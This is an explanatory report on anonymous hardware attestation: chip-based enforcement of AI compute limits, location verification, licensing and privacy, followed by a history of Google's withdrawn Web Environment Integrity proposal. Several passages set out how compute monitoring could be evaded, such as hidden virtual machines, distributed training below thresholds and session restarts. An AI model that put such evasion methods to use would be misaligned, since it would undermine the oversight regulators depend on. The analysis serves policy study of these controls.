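With basenames, a tighter limit always requires more linkability. Changing from hourly to daily basenames cuts the number of visitors the thief can appear to be from 720 to 30, but lets the website follow the owner for a whole day. Lueks and colleagues recommend periods so short that a person would normally visit each verifier only once per period, which is good for privacy but lets a thief appear as a new visitor many more times.

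Allowing a limited number of anonymous uses is a better compromise, because an owner's visits can't be linked if they stay within the limit. But the website has to set the limit high enough for its busiest honest visitors, and a thief can use the full allowance every day. If the limit is low, the website has to turn away owners who exceed it or let them repeat a tag, which links those visits.

Each limit in the table also applies to only one website, so a thief who can make ten visits a day at each of 1,000 websites can make 10,000 a day. To impose a single limit, the websites would have to use the same base and check each tag against a shared list. The tags still wouldn't link the visits of an owner who stayed within the limit, but whoever kept the list could see when every visit took place and to which website.

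## Could every processor prove compliance without identifying its owner?

A processor can prove anonymously that it is genuine and runs approved software, and a verifier can limit how often a stolen key works. That may be enough for a website that wants to keep out bots. A regulator enforcing a limit on AI computation also has to deal with processors that never respond, and to add up the work done by the rest.

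### What the AI proposals keep private

The main proposals for enforcing AI rules through chips are all presented as protecting privacy. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests two mechanisms. The first, "verification", would let a chip's user prove a claim, such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over sensitive data. The second, an operating licence, is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically for the chip to keep working. CNAS argues that neither mechanism needs secret monitoring or a back door.

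*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold an AI chip and a second processor, through which all the chip's data would pass. The second processor could sign a statement that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. It could also block computations that break a rule.

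Gloria Z would build on the trusted execution environments that cloud companies already sell. An AI company's servers would attest to running software that passes every request through safety filters and logs the computation used. An auditor would inspect that software instead of reading customers' conversations.

All three proposals hide what a chip computed, but not whose chip it is. CNAS wants a way to track who owns data centre AI chips. Petrie and colleagues expect an international body to register all powerful AI chips in a database. Gloria Z's auditor knows which company it is auditing. Identifying the owner is reasonable for a data centre, because the regulator probably knows the owner already. The company mainly wants to protect its models and its customers' data.

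None of these proposals covers every processor. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) write in *Interim Report*, an earlier report on flexHEG, that the mechanisms belong in data centres, "not on anyone's personal devices". CNAS allows for limited mechanisms on consumer graphics processors, but only if governments put those processors under export controls. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% (one in 400,000) of all chips produced as of 2023.

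### Five claims a processor might have to prove

| Claim | Can a chip prove it anonymously? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Yes | Thieves can copy extracted keys |
| Its firmware is approved | Yes | Somebody has to decide what to approve |
| A limit is in force | Yes, if approved firmware or hardware enforces the limit | The owner may be able to tamper with the chip |
| Its past computation is below a limit | Yes, for one chip | The rule may apply to many chips together |
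| It is in a particular country | Partly | One chip can answer for another |

The cryptography for the first two claims already exists. The third uses the same kind of proof as the second, because a chip with approved firmware has whatever limits that firmware enforces. But the proof is only as reliable as the enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working and concludes that hardware off-switches and on-chip meters still need research. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely.

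A limit in force today doesn't show what the chip did last month, so a claim about past computation needs a counter the owner can't reset. Nvidia's H100, a data centre AI chip, already counts its operations. Ansari considers these counters a weak defence against cheating, because they exist for debugging and firmware can access them.

The exact count could also identify the chip. Few chips would have performed the same number of operations, and next month's count would continue from this month's. The chip should therefore prove in zero knowledge that its count is below the limit, without revealing the count.

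US lawmakers are trying to make location a compulsory claim. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China, would require a way to check where chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and timed signals as possible methods. The US chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that applies only to chips exported to, or moved within, foreign countries. In November 2026, Congress was considering the bill as part of the annual defence bill.

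Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how the timed signals work. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away. The server doesn't learn the chip's exact location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

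The chip could sign its reply anonymously, but a simple anonymous signature would not show the regulator whether all the chips sold to a Malaysian company are still in Malaysia. If the company had smuggled out 999 of its 1,000 chips, the last one could answer 1,000 times, and the regulator could not tell that the replies came from the same chip.

A basename that changes every day would prevent this. Each chip would have one tag per day, so 1,000 different tags would show that 1,000 genuine chips were near the server, but not which ones. If every company's chips used the same basename, the regulator would also notice a chip that answered for two companies. The chips would be anonymous, but the company would still have to give its name to show that it had the right number of chips.

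The signature would also have to be quick. Brickell and Li gave 20 milliseconds as the upper limit for an EPID signature. A delay that long would make a chip look up to 3,000 km further away than it is, unless the chip did most of the calculation in advance.

### What five billion daily checks would involve

The numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the problem. Suppose that 5 billion devices each answer one compliance check a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average rate is:

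$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000{,}000}{86{,}400} \approx 58{,}000 \text{ checks a second}$$

More proofs would arrive at busy times, for example if phones ran the check when their owners woke up, but checking them still looks manageable. One of Hofmann and colleagues' systems took 31 milliseconds to check a proof on a laptop. At that speed, about 1,800 laptops could keep up with the average rate.

Revocation is a bigger problem. Suppose attackers extract one key in a million each year and the issuer learns about every theft. The table compares one worldwide group with groups of one million devices, using EPID's processing time of about 10 milliseconds per listed signature.

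| | One worldwide group | Groups of one million |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 5,000 |
| Keys revoked each year | 5,000 | About 1 per group |
| Keys revoked after ten years | 50,000 | About 10 per group |
| Time a device spends on the list after ten years | Over 8 minutes per signature | 0.1 seconds per signature |
| Devices left after a website sees three details that 1 device in 50 shares | 40,000 | 8 |

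Small groups make revocation practical, but every signature reveals which of the 5,000 groups the device belongs to. The last row illustrates how this could reduce the owner's privacy, using the earlier example of three ordinary details.

The table also assumes that thefts are scattered evenly, which is unlikely because a design flaw usually affects every chip of the same model. If 50 million devices had the flaw and the issuer had spread them across all the groups, it would have to revoke 10,000 keys in each. If the issuer had instead grouped devices by model, verifiers could reject just the affected groups, but every signature would reveal the device's model.

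A daily basename is a better solution because each device answers only once a day, which leaves the regulator almost nothing to link. The regulator can also look up each tag in a list of revoked tags, however long the list is, as in Lueks and colleagues' scheme.

If a thief copied a secret that wasn't on the list, the regulator would see the same tag more than once but couldn't tell which device was the real one. If it accepted only the first response, a thief who answered before the owner could lock the owner out for the day.

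### Devices that never answer

With daily tags, the regulator can count compliant devices. Suppose it receives 4.95 billion different tags. It then knows that 50 million devices didn't send one, but not which ones. Most are probably broken or switched off. If 100,000 of them were running a forbidden training job, they would make up only 0.2% of the missing devices. With random bases, the regulator couldn't do this count.

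With ordinary attestation, a regulator can easily list the devices that haven't reported by comparing the serial numbers it has received with a register of all the chips ever sold. The regulator can't make that comparison in an anonymous system, so the system works only if a device loses something by not passing the check.

An online service could refuse devices that don't pass. This might work for an app store or a cloud service, but a person who already has enough chips, data and electricity can train a model without connecting to anything. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that flexHEG devices could refuse to work with devices that had outdated rules, and could withhold advanced AI models from them. They weren't sure that this would give owners enough reason to stay up to date.

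The alternative is for the chip to disable itself, as it would under CNAS's operating licence. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a graphics processor runs at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expires. A chip that never responds would soon be of little use to anyone, so the regulator wouldn't need to find it.

A chip could renew its licence without identifying itself. It would send the regulator a new random number with an anonymous proof of compliance, and the regulator would sign the number. The chip would accept only a signature on its own number, so nobody could copy the licence to another chip. The regulator could still refuse to renew the licence of a particular chip that smugglers had stolen. Under EPID, it would ask the issuer to put that chip's join tag on the revocation list.

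This solves the problem of silent devices in principle, but it gives whoever renews the licences the power to switch off the chips. Ansari expects many countries to find that unacceptable and considers it the main objection to remote shutdown. The power would be far greater if it covered every processor. If the licensing service failed for longer than the licences lasted, phones and hospital computers could stop working as well as AI servers.

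Older chips would have no such lock. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, estimate that chips with flexHEG built in would displace other chips in the most advanced AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started designing them. Personal devices might take longer, since people can keep using an old laptop that would be useless to a leading AI company.

A chip's attestation can also be accurate but cover only part of its work. Gloria Z explains that the software managing a server could start a second virtual machine next to the one that attests. The attesting machine couldn't detect the other because the two are isolated. Every chip in a data centre could therefore seem fully occupied with permitted work while a small share of its capacity went to something else.

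Better signatures wouldn't reveal the second machine, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as the data centre's power use and network traffic. Gloria Z also suggests surprise challenges that a chip can answer in time only if it has the declared model in its fast memory. These methods are practical at a known data centre, but an auditor couldn't measure the power use of a home computer without knowing whose home it was in.

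### Adding up computation across devices

Some rules limit the total computation used to train a model, however many chips share the work. Suppose that someone divides a training run among 100,000 consumer graphics processors. Each performs $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds:

$$100{,}000 \times (5 \times 10^{13}) \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{25}$$

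This exceeds $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold at which, as Ansari explains, the EU's AI Act places extra obligations on a model's developer. But each processor has performed only $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about 1/77,000 of the threshold. If each one truthfully proved that its own total was below $10^{25}$, all 100,000 would pass.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them forbid training above a set limit, which ranges from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. At the speeds in this example, reaching these limits in a month would take between 7,700 and 7.7 million processors.

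The calculation assumes that no processor ever waits for another, but home internet connections are slow, so in practice the processors would spend much of their time waiting. However, Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a developer who links many small clusters over consumer-grade connections, keeping each one below the reporting threshold. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), there is still no precise estimate of how much computing power people could pool from consumer graphics processors.

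Anonymous reports don't solve this problem. The regulator could add up the reports from all 5 billion devices, but it couldn't learn anything about a particular model from the total. To do that, it would need to know which devices worked on the same model, and anonymity is meant to hide such links between devices.

Petrie and Aarne describe a way for chips to keep the total themselves. Each chip picks a random session number when it starts up and keeps a log of how many operations each session has performed. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it also sends its log, which the receiving chip merges with its own.

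The log prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log lists 2,000 operations for A's session and 1,000 for B's, so A can calculate the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 MB, which is small compared with the other data such chips exchange.

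This protects privacy fairly well because the session numbers are temporary and the final statement can show only that the total is below the limit. But a cheater could stop a training run just before it reached the limit, save the unfinished model, and load it as if it were ordinary data into a new session, where the count would start at zero.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for data from outside, or that the chips could delay accepting it. If each run could use at most $10^{26}$ operations and outside data had to wait three months, someone who kept restarting would need at least 30 months to reach $10^{27}$. A delay of a few seconds might disrupt a cheater running several parts of the same job at once.

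An AI data centre could perhaps tolerate these restrictions, but a home computer couldn't. Almost everything that reaches its graphics processor comes from outside, including web pages, games and video calls. No auditor could vouch for all of it, and even a delay of a few seconds would ruin a video call.

### Which remedies would work?

A local limit protects privacy best, because the chips enforce it without reporting to anyone. Petrie and colleagues described a version in 2024 in which chips agree on which of them belong to a cluster and check that their combined speed is below a limit. The chips then allow only very slow communication with chips outside the cluster. A cheater could partly get around this by training a model as several separate networks that rarely need to communicate.

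A limit on each chip's total computation would be harder on honest owners. Suppose each consumer graphics processor could perform only $10^{19}$ operations a month. A cheater would then need a million processors to reach $10^{25}$ operations in a month, instead of about 77,000. But an honest owner would use up the allowance after 56 hours at full speed, or less than two hours of gaming a day.

If each chip had a pseudonym that changed every month, the regulator could add up that chip's reports for the month, but could not combine reports from different chips. Combining the reports from an owner's chips would require all the owner's devices to share a pseudonym, which would let the regulator link their phone, laptop and games console each month. The regulator would still miss a training run spread across the computers of 100,000 volunteers or hacking victims.

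Another option is to let small users stay anonymous and require anyone above a threshold to identify themselves. This suits companies with large clusters, which are hard to hide and often already known to the regulator. But people can split their work to stay below the threshold, much as money launderers split cash deposits to avoid a bank's reporting rules. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls for better ways to detect this and describes the existing work as preliminary.

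The simplest remedy is to exempt small devices. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers clusters with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips, a limit far above an ordinary home computer. Sixteen H100s are about as fast as 316 of the consumer processors in the example. A cluster of that speed would have to run at full speed for about two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, and for 20 years to perform $10^{25}$.

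Exempting small devices is the best of these remedies, although it means giving up on checking every processor. An exemption would leave the network of 100,000 home processors unchecked, but a universal anonymous check would have passed every one of them anyway, so it would add little protection in the one case that might justify including personal devices. Investigators would have to find such a network in other ways, such as through its internet traffic or from an informer.

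### Could private monitoring become surveillance?

The strongest political objection to a universal check is that somebody could easily convert it into a tracking system. Every device would already contain the hardware, and a regulator would be receiving the reports. A firmware update could replace the daily basename with a permanent one, without any change to the chips, and the regulator could then recognise each device from one day to the next.

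Owners might not be able to refuse the update. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for instance, that flexHEG devices could require new firmware every three months and stop the AI chip from working without it. That is a sensible way to fix security flaws quickly, but a new tracking rule would reach the devices just as quickly.

Supporters of these mechanisms acknowledge the danger. Petrie and colleagues write that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes expanding reporting in stages. The people responsible for AI hardware would first report its computation to their own country's agency, and later to an international agency as well. After a further update, the hardware would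 report directly to the international agency.

The usual reply is that open, auditable hardware would prevent abuse. If anyone can inspect the chip's design and firmware, a manufacturer or government will have trouble hiding a tracking function. Gloria Z points out that several projects, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, already publish designs for security chips, some of which are used in commercial products. An outside auditor could also use attestation to check that a government wasn't using its own AI systems for surveillance.

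Closed chip designs make even a simple accusation hard to settle. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Independent experts could at least look for those functions in an open design.

But openness protects people from secret changes, not public ones. If a law required a permanent basename, everyone could read the new firmware and see how it tracked them, but their devices would still stop working if they didn't install it. An open design also doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it, and Gloria Z acknowledges that chip manufacturing and supply chains remain hard to inspect.

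Petrie and colleagues propose further safeguards. The chips would send no information without their owner's permission and could work without an internet connection. They would accept new rules only if several countries had signed them, which would make it harder for one government to use the system for its own political ends. Requiring several signatures would help less if the governments wanted the same thing, and even countries that disagree about most things might all want to trace a device's owner.

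The 2024 report also suggests giving owners a permanent right to return to a basic set of rules, such as only a limit on cluster size. This is the strongest safeguard because it doesn't depend on what later governments want. But a cheater might use it to return to old firmware with a known flaw, unless the basic rules also received security fixes. Online services could also refuse devices that used only the basic rules, which would discourage owners from using the right.

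Petrie and colleagues also argue that governments don't need flexHEG for surveillance, because they could allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful AI chips and order those companies to monitor their customers. This is a good answer for data centres, where the cloud company already knows its customers and flexHEG might reveal less about them, but a poor one for personal devices, because there is no cloud company between a person and their own laptop. A compulsory check on the laptop would give governments a power over home computers that they don't have today.

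## Why was Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal rejected in 2023?

In April 2023, engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which would have let any website ask a visitor's browser for an attestation. Google withdrew it in November, after protests from rival browser makers, digital rights campaigners and some of the engineers who oversee Google's browser project. Most of them worried more about who would still be able to use the web than about anonymity.

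### What WEI would have done

Websites often fingerprint devices to tell people from bots, which also makes tracking possible. In *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023) suggested using a signed verdict about the device instead. They wanted to help advertisers pay only for ads that humans see and social networks spot fake engagement. They also hoped to catch password guessing, mass account creation, phishing through malicious apps, and cheating in online games.

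A check would have worked as follows:

1. The page writes a short text that identifies one particular request, such as an address and a session number. The browser adds the website's domain, hashes the result and sends the hash to the attester.
2. The attester, probably Google Play on an Android phone, judges whether the device is trustworthy. It signs a token that contains its own name, its verdict and the hash.
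3. The page passes the token, which is about 500 bytes long, to the website's server.
4. The server checks the signature with the attester's public key, confirms that the hash matches the request, and decides what to do.

The hash would have prevented a bot from using a stolen token for a different request. It would also have hidden the website's name from the attester, although an attester could have found the name by hashing guesses if the page's text was predictable. Websites could also have asked the attester for extra information, such as whether the device had been unusually active, but that request would normally have shown the attester which website the device was visiting.

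Wiser and colleagues ruled out giving websites a unique device ID. They wanted coarse verdicts, such as low, medium or high trust, and separate tokens for each website so that two sites couldn't match them. But they hadn't decided whether the token should name the browser, or whether it should help websites limit requests from a single device.

Wiser and colleagues considered Privacy Pass, but with blind tokens, websites couldn't have told an attester which of its verdicts were wrong. They wanted to inspect a limited number of attestations while preventing large-scale tracking. They were exploring whether two separate organisations could share the attester's job, but had no finished design.

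### The holdback

Wiser and colleagues recognised that websites might refuse anyone without a good verdict. To discourage this, they considered a "holdback", in which some devices that could send a token would act as if they couldn't. In a GitHub comment that someone reposted as *Google employee responds to all the negative feedback WEI*, Wiser suggested doing this perhaps 5% or 10% of the time.

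Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 visits from honest people whose devices support WEI, and 100,000 from bots that send no token. Without a holdback, the website could block every visit without a token and lose none of those people. With a 5% holdback, 50,000 of the honest visits would also arrive without a token, and the website would lose them if it kept blocking. This would protect someone using Linux or a new browser, because the website couldn't tell that person from a Chrome user in the holdback.

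The website could still use the tokens as statistics. If it received 950,000 tokens, it would expect the holdback to account for about 50,000 visits without tokens. If it saw 150,000 such visits, it could conclude that about 100,000 came from bots or unsupported devices, but it wouldn't know which ones.

The holdback therefore protected people by making the check less useful. Wiser (2023) acknowledged this drawback in *Intent to Prototype*, posted to blink-dev, a mailing list for engineers who work on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. He wrote that bots could hide in the holdback and that anti-fraud companies had already told Google they would get less value from WEI if it had one.

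The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the holdback would also fail to protect people. EFF's *WEI?* predicts that many websites would accept losing a few visitors, or tell them to reset their browser data until they got a token. If each reset gave a new 5% chance of being in the holdback, one reset would reduce the share of honest Chrome users without a token from 5% to 0.25%. A Linux user without an attester would fail every time, so the website could eventually tell Linux users from Chrome users in the holdback.

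EFF also pointed out that Google had a conflict of interest in choosing the holdback percentage. A small holdback would let Google verify more ad clicks and charge more for them, while a large one would mainly help people build competing browsers.

### From announcement to withdrawal

Google's team discussed WEI on 28 April with an anti-fraud group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. On 8 May, Wiser announced on blink-dev that Google planned to build a prototype, initially for Android.

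The first objection came four days later from someone with a rooted phone (one whose owner has taken full control of its operating system), who feared losing access to parts of the web. Wiser replied the same day that he shared the concern, and pointed to the holdback. Rick Byers, one of the "API owners" who approve new Chromium features, asked how WEI would affect someone building a new browser. Only four people, including Wiser, posted in May, and the discussion then stopped for two months.

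Discussion resumed in July, as criticism spread on GitHub and in the press. On 20 July, Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, urged Google to retract the proposal. Alex Russell, an API owner from Microsoft, asked whether it would strengthen the two companies that dominate mobile phones. On 28 July, Byers wrote that he would not personally approve even a limited trial of WEI in its current form.

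By September, Google had given up on WEI for ordinary browsers. Philipp Pfeiffenberger, who co-wrote the explainer, said so at a meeting whose minutes are in W3C's *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023). He accepted that the holdback hadn't gone far enough, because users could override it and neither they nor the browser had a reason to maintain it. On 2 November, Google formally dropped the proposal on blink-dev and promised to remove its code from Chromium.

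Google kept a narrower experiment, the Android WebView Media Integrity API. According to a report by Thomas Claburn quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), it provides a similar attestation, but only for WebViews, which are browser windows inside Android apps. Wiser and colleagues had already argued that WebViews were less controversial, because the surrounding app can request a more detailed attestation directly.

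### What would the device reveal?

Tracking was a minor theme in the main statements against WEI. Mozilla and Brave didn't argue that WEI itself would track people. Vivaldi asked whether attesters would receive data about people's online behavior, since the proposal aimed to separate humans from bots but didn't fully explain how.

EFF was more concerned that people would lose the ability to mislead intrusive websites. Browsers describe themselves to websites voluntarily, and privacy tools can send a false but plausible description. This protects people from websites that would block them for withholding one. With WEI, a device's owner could have refused to send an attestation, but couldn't have changed how it described the device.

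### Who would be locked out?

In *NEW*, Julien Picalausa, a developer at the browser company Vivaldi, argued that every new browser would start out untrusted and have to persuade the attesters to accept it. He expected Google, Microsoft and Apple to be the attesters for their own systems, which left no obvious one for Linux. People with old systems that didn't support WEI would also gradually lose access to websites. Vivaldi couldn't avoid the problem by ignoring WEI, because websites could then refuse its users.

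Mozilla opposed the proposal on principle. Anyone can join the web by following its public standards, so no single party decides which devices, operating systems and browsers people may use. Mozilla thought that any mechanism restricting those choices was harmful and that the holdback was unlikely to work.

Yoav Weiss, another API owner, was most worried about a signed statement naming the browser. Some websites work properly only if a browser claims to be Chrome, so smaller browsers based on Chromium often have to make that claim, and a signed name would show that it was false.

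Wiser replied on GitHub that the token would not identify the browser, although the explainer had left that question open. He also promised that people would be able to browse without WEI. The explainer required attesters to offer the same terms to every browser that met basic requirements. But Wiser and colleagues acknowledged that websites might still exclude whole operating systems.

### Could people still use ad blockers?

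Google said people could still use browser extensions, developer tools and accessibility features. Rescorla explains in Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* why he didn't see how WEI could allow this and still achieve all its aims.

If the token covers only the device, a limit on tokens per device could make large-scale fraud more expensive, but it wouldn't stop a gamer from cheating with software on a single genuine phone. To prevent that, the token has to cover the browser, and probably the operating system too.

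An extension can greatly change how an approved browser behaves, so a website must either trust every extension, including any that help people cheat, or accept only those on an approved list. Rescorla thought websites would have a large financial incentive to use such a list to exclude ad blockers. The explainer did not list this as a use for WEI, but did not clearly rule it out.

Palmer expected publishers to reject any browser that supported extensions. He thought they might get away with it because Chrome's mobile version already lacked extensions, and more people browse on phones than on any other kind of device.

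Mozilla warned that efforts to block non-human traffic would probably obstruct search engines, web archives, and the assistive technologies that read and transform web pages for people. Pfeiffenberger conceded at the W3C meeting that assistive technology is one of the first tools people use to automate a browser. A system that blocks all automation could therefore also block a blind person's screen reader.

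EFF added that owners might not be able to fix the problem themselves. Investigating or bypassing a device's security chip is legally risky in the US, and distributing a tool to do so can lead to prison.

### Who would gain power?

Brave said it would not include WEI, even though its browser is based on Chromium. Writing for Brave in *Web Environment Integrity*, Snyder argued that WEI would shift power from users to large websites and advertisers, including Google's own services. He saw it as the latest in a series of Google proposals that made unwanted content harder to block.

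Picalausa worried that Google would be judging browsers that compete with Chrome. Google could also spread WEI by requiring it on its own services or on websites that show its ads. He argued that losing access to Google's services alone would be fatal for most browsers.

Google's main defence was that the alternatives could be worse. Wiser pointed out that websites find it harder to detect fraud as browsers reveal less about their users, and may respond with more CAPTCHAs, text-message checks, compulsory logins or hidden fingerprinting. EFF accepted that WEI might reduce some real abuse, but compared it to handcuffing every shopper to prevent shoplifting. It saw bots as mainly the websites' problem, which they shouldn't solve by taking control away from everyone else.

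People benefit when websites stop fraud, as Wiser argued with the example of fans who lose concert tickets to bots. But the people who would lose access because they use Linux or a modified phone might not be the ones who get the tickets.

### Would better anonymity have saved WEI?

If Google had used blind tokens like Apple's, they would have answered Weiss's objection, because they would have identified neither the visitor nor the browser. But a Linux user without an attester would still have had no token, and a website could still have demanded one.

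One commenter on blink-dev collected 15 fears about WEI, many of them from closed discussions on GitHub. Only one was mainly about identifying people, and another mentioned Google's tracking as a reason not to trust the company. The rest were about issues such as lockouts, ad blockers, accessibility, web archives and Google's dominance. On that rough count, better anonymity would have answered about a tenth of the arguments. The list doesn't show how many people held each view, but the statements from Mozilla, Brave, Vivaldi and EFF contain a similar mix of objections.

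Mozilla's later position supports this estimate. In 2026, Mozilla praised Apple's tokens for preventing websites from linking people's visits, but still opposed them because they tie access to expensive hardware from a few companies.

A narrower goal might have helped more. Justin Schuh, commenting as an independent observer, argued on blink-dev that Google had combined two separate questions, whether a visitor is a real person and whether their device is unmodified. A real person can use a rooted phone, and as Byers pointed out, a bot could operate an unmodified device by controlling its screen, keyboard and mouse.

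### Why did Google give up?

In its withdrawal notice, Google gave no detailed reason beyond the feedback it had received. EFF wrote in 2026 that public outrage had ended the project. That is probably true, but the outrage mattered largely because it drew in people with influence over Chromium. The announcement attracted little attention on blink-dev in May. By early August, Byers and Russell, whose approval Google would have wanted, had both said the proposal couldn't go ahead as written.

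Google may also have given little weight to the angriest critics. Byers reported physical threats and doxxing (publishing people's private details) and encouraged the team to ignore feedback from forums that tolerated abuse.

Google hadn't submitted WEI to the W3C for adoption as a standard, so the W3C never formally rejected it. The W3C clarified this in plehegar's *Web Environment Integrity has no standing at W3C; understanding new W3C work* (2023). Moon (2023) also corrected a press claim that the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new designs, had written feedback on the proposal, when the group had done nothing official. But opposition from other browser makers made WEI unlikely to become a shared standard.

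Google also had relatively little work to abandon when it dropped WEI. Wiser's draft specification, *Web Environment Integrity*, listed its status as "DREAM", and Google had written only prototype code.

Competition law may have made Google more cautious. At the time, Google was trying to stop Chrome from supporting third-party cookies, which advertisers use to track people across websites. Google said in its report for the third quarter of 2023 that it first had to address the concerns of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. A new feature that might exclude rival browsers could have added to those concerns. Picalausa also thought EU law would probably prevent a few companies from deciding which browsers people could use.

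EFF notes that Google has lost three US antitrust cases since withdrawing the proposal. The lawsuits had begun before the withdrawal, but neither Wiser nor Pfeiffenberger mentioned competition law when explaining the decision, so its influence is a guess.

The best-supported explanation is that Google couldn't find a workable size for the holdback. It had to be large enough to protect people without approved devices, but small enough for anti-fraud companies to find the tokens useful. Pfeiffenberger's September account fits this explanation, and nobody on blink-dev had found a percentage that satisfied both sides.

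### How much of this was public opinion?

The available numbers don't measure public opinion. Twenty-two people posted in the blink-dev discussion, including Wiser and a few others who sympathised with his aims. The discussion had 10,842 views, but viewing it doesn't mean objecting to the proposal. *Mozilla opposes Web Integrity API proposal*, narwhal's post on a forum for Firefox users, linked to Mozilla's statement. It received about 1,780 votes and 210 comments, but people who read that forum have already shown an interest in an alternative to Chrome.

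The organisations that objected weren't neutral either. Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi make browsers that compete with Chrome, and WEI might have shut those browsers out of websites. That gave the companies a good reason to study the proposal carefully, but also a commercial reason to oppose it.

Some technical people saw advantages in WEI. Tom Jones, who works on digital wallets, was disappointed when Google abandoned it, because he wanted web apps to be able to prove they were running in a trustworthy environment. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes the security journalist Catalin Cimpanu, who thought WEI could be ideal for fighting banking malware and phishing sites but feared it would kill ad blockers.

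Most people don't modify their phones or compile their own browsers, so they might have passed the check without noticing, and some might have welcomed fewer CAPTCHAs. But they might have been furious if their ad blockers had stopped working. The developers' protest can't show which reaction would have been more common. Wiser and colleagues cite a survey of possible uses for attestation, but they don't report any findings from it about what web users would accept.

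A survey on that question would have to mention WEI's drawbacks as well as its benefits. People would probably answer "Would you like websites to stop asking you to solve puzzles?" very differently from "Should websites be able to reject you because of your browser?", though both could describe WEI. The survey would also need to ask separately about anonymity, since somebody might object to a check that identifies them but accept an anonymous one.

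The protest is stronger evidence of opposition to attestation on the open web than to attestation in general. EFF opposed a ban on attestation and suggested that it could help voting-machine makers check equipment or human rights workers find out whether a government had infected their devices. A check on AI chips in a data centre might avoid many of the objections to WEI, because it wouldn't affect what people could do with their own computers. A compulsory check on every processor would be much closer to WEI.

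## Why have other device checks spread while Web Environment Integrity failed?

When Google proposed WEI, Android apps could already check phones in much the same way through Play Integrity, a service for app developers that Google had introduced in February 2022. Since WEI's withdrawal, Mozilla has added Play Integrity to Firefox for Android, and Google has begun testing a phone check for websites. A European Union project has also made protected hardware a requirement for proving one's age anonymously.

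### Play Integrity in Android apps

*AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) explains that the phone collects evidence about itself and sends it to Google's servers. Google returns a signed, encrypted token with its verdicts on the app, the device and the user. The developer's server reads the token and decides what to do.

Google's device verdict has several levels. According to *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), the basic level allows phones that Google hasn't certified. The next level, device integrity, requires a certified phone and, from Android 13 on, hardware evidence that the phone started a certified manufacturer's operating system.

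This shuts out people who replace their phone's software with GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused system built from Android's open-source code. GrapheneOS passes the basic check, but Google hasn't certified it. Its developers don't try to trick the check, because any trick would stop working when Google improved the check. Android Developers Blog (2025) recommends prompts that apps can show to help users whose phones fail, for example by updating Google's software. These prompts don't help someone whose whole operating system is uncertified.

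MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 apps, collected in April 2025, for traces of Play Integrity and its predecessor, SafetyNet. They found Play Integrity in about 9% of apps with at least a million downloads, but in only 2.5% of banking apps and 2% of government apps. GrapheneOS, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Attestation News*, says that banks and government services are the main adopters. They may both be right, because the study gives a large bank's app the same weight as an abandoned one, and more than half of the government apps hadn't been updated in two and a half years. The data also predate most of the disputes below.

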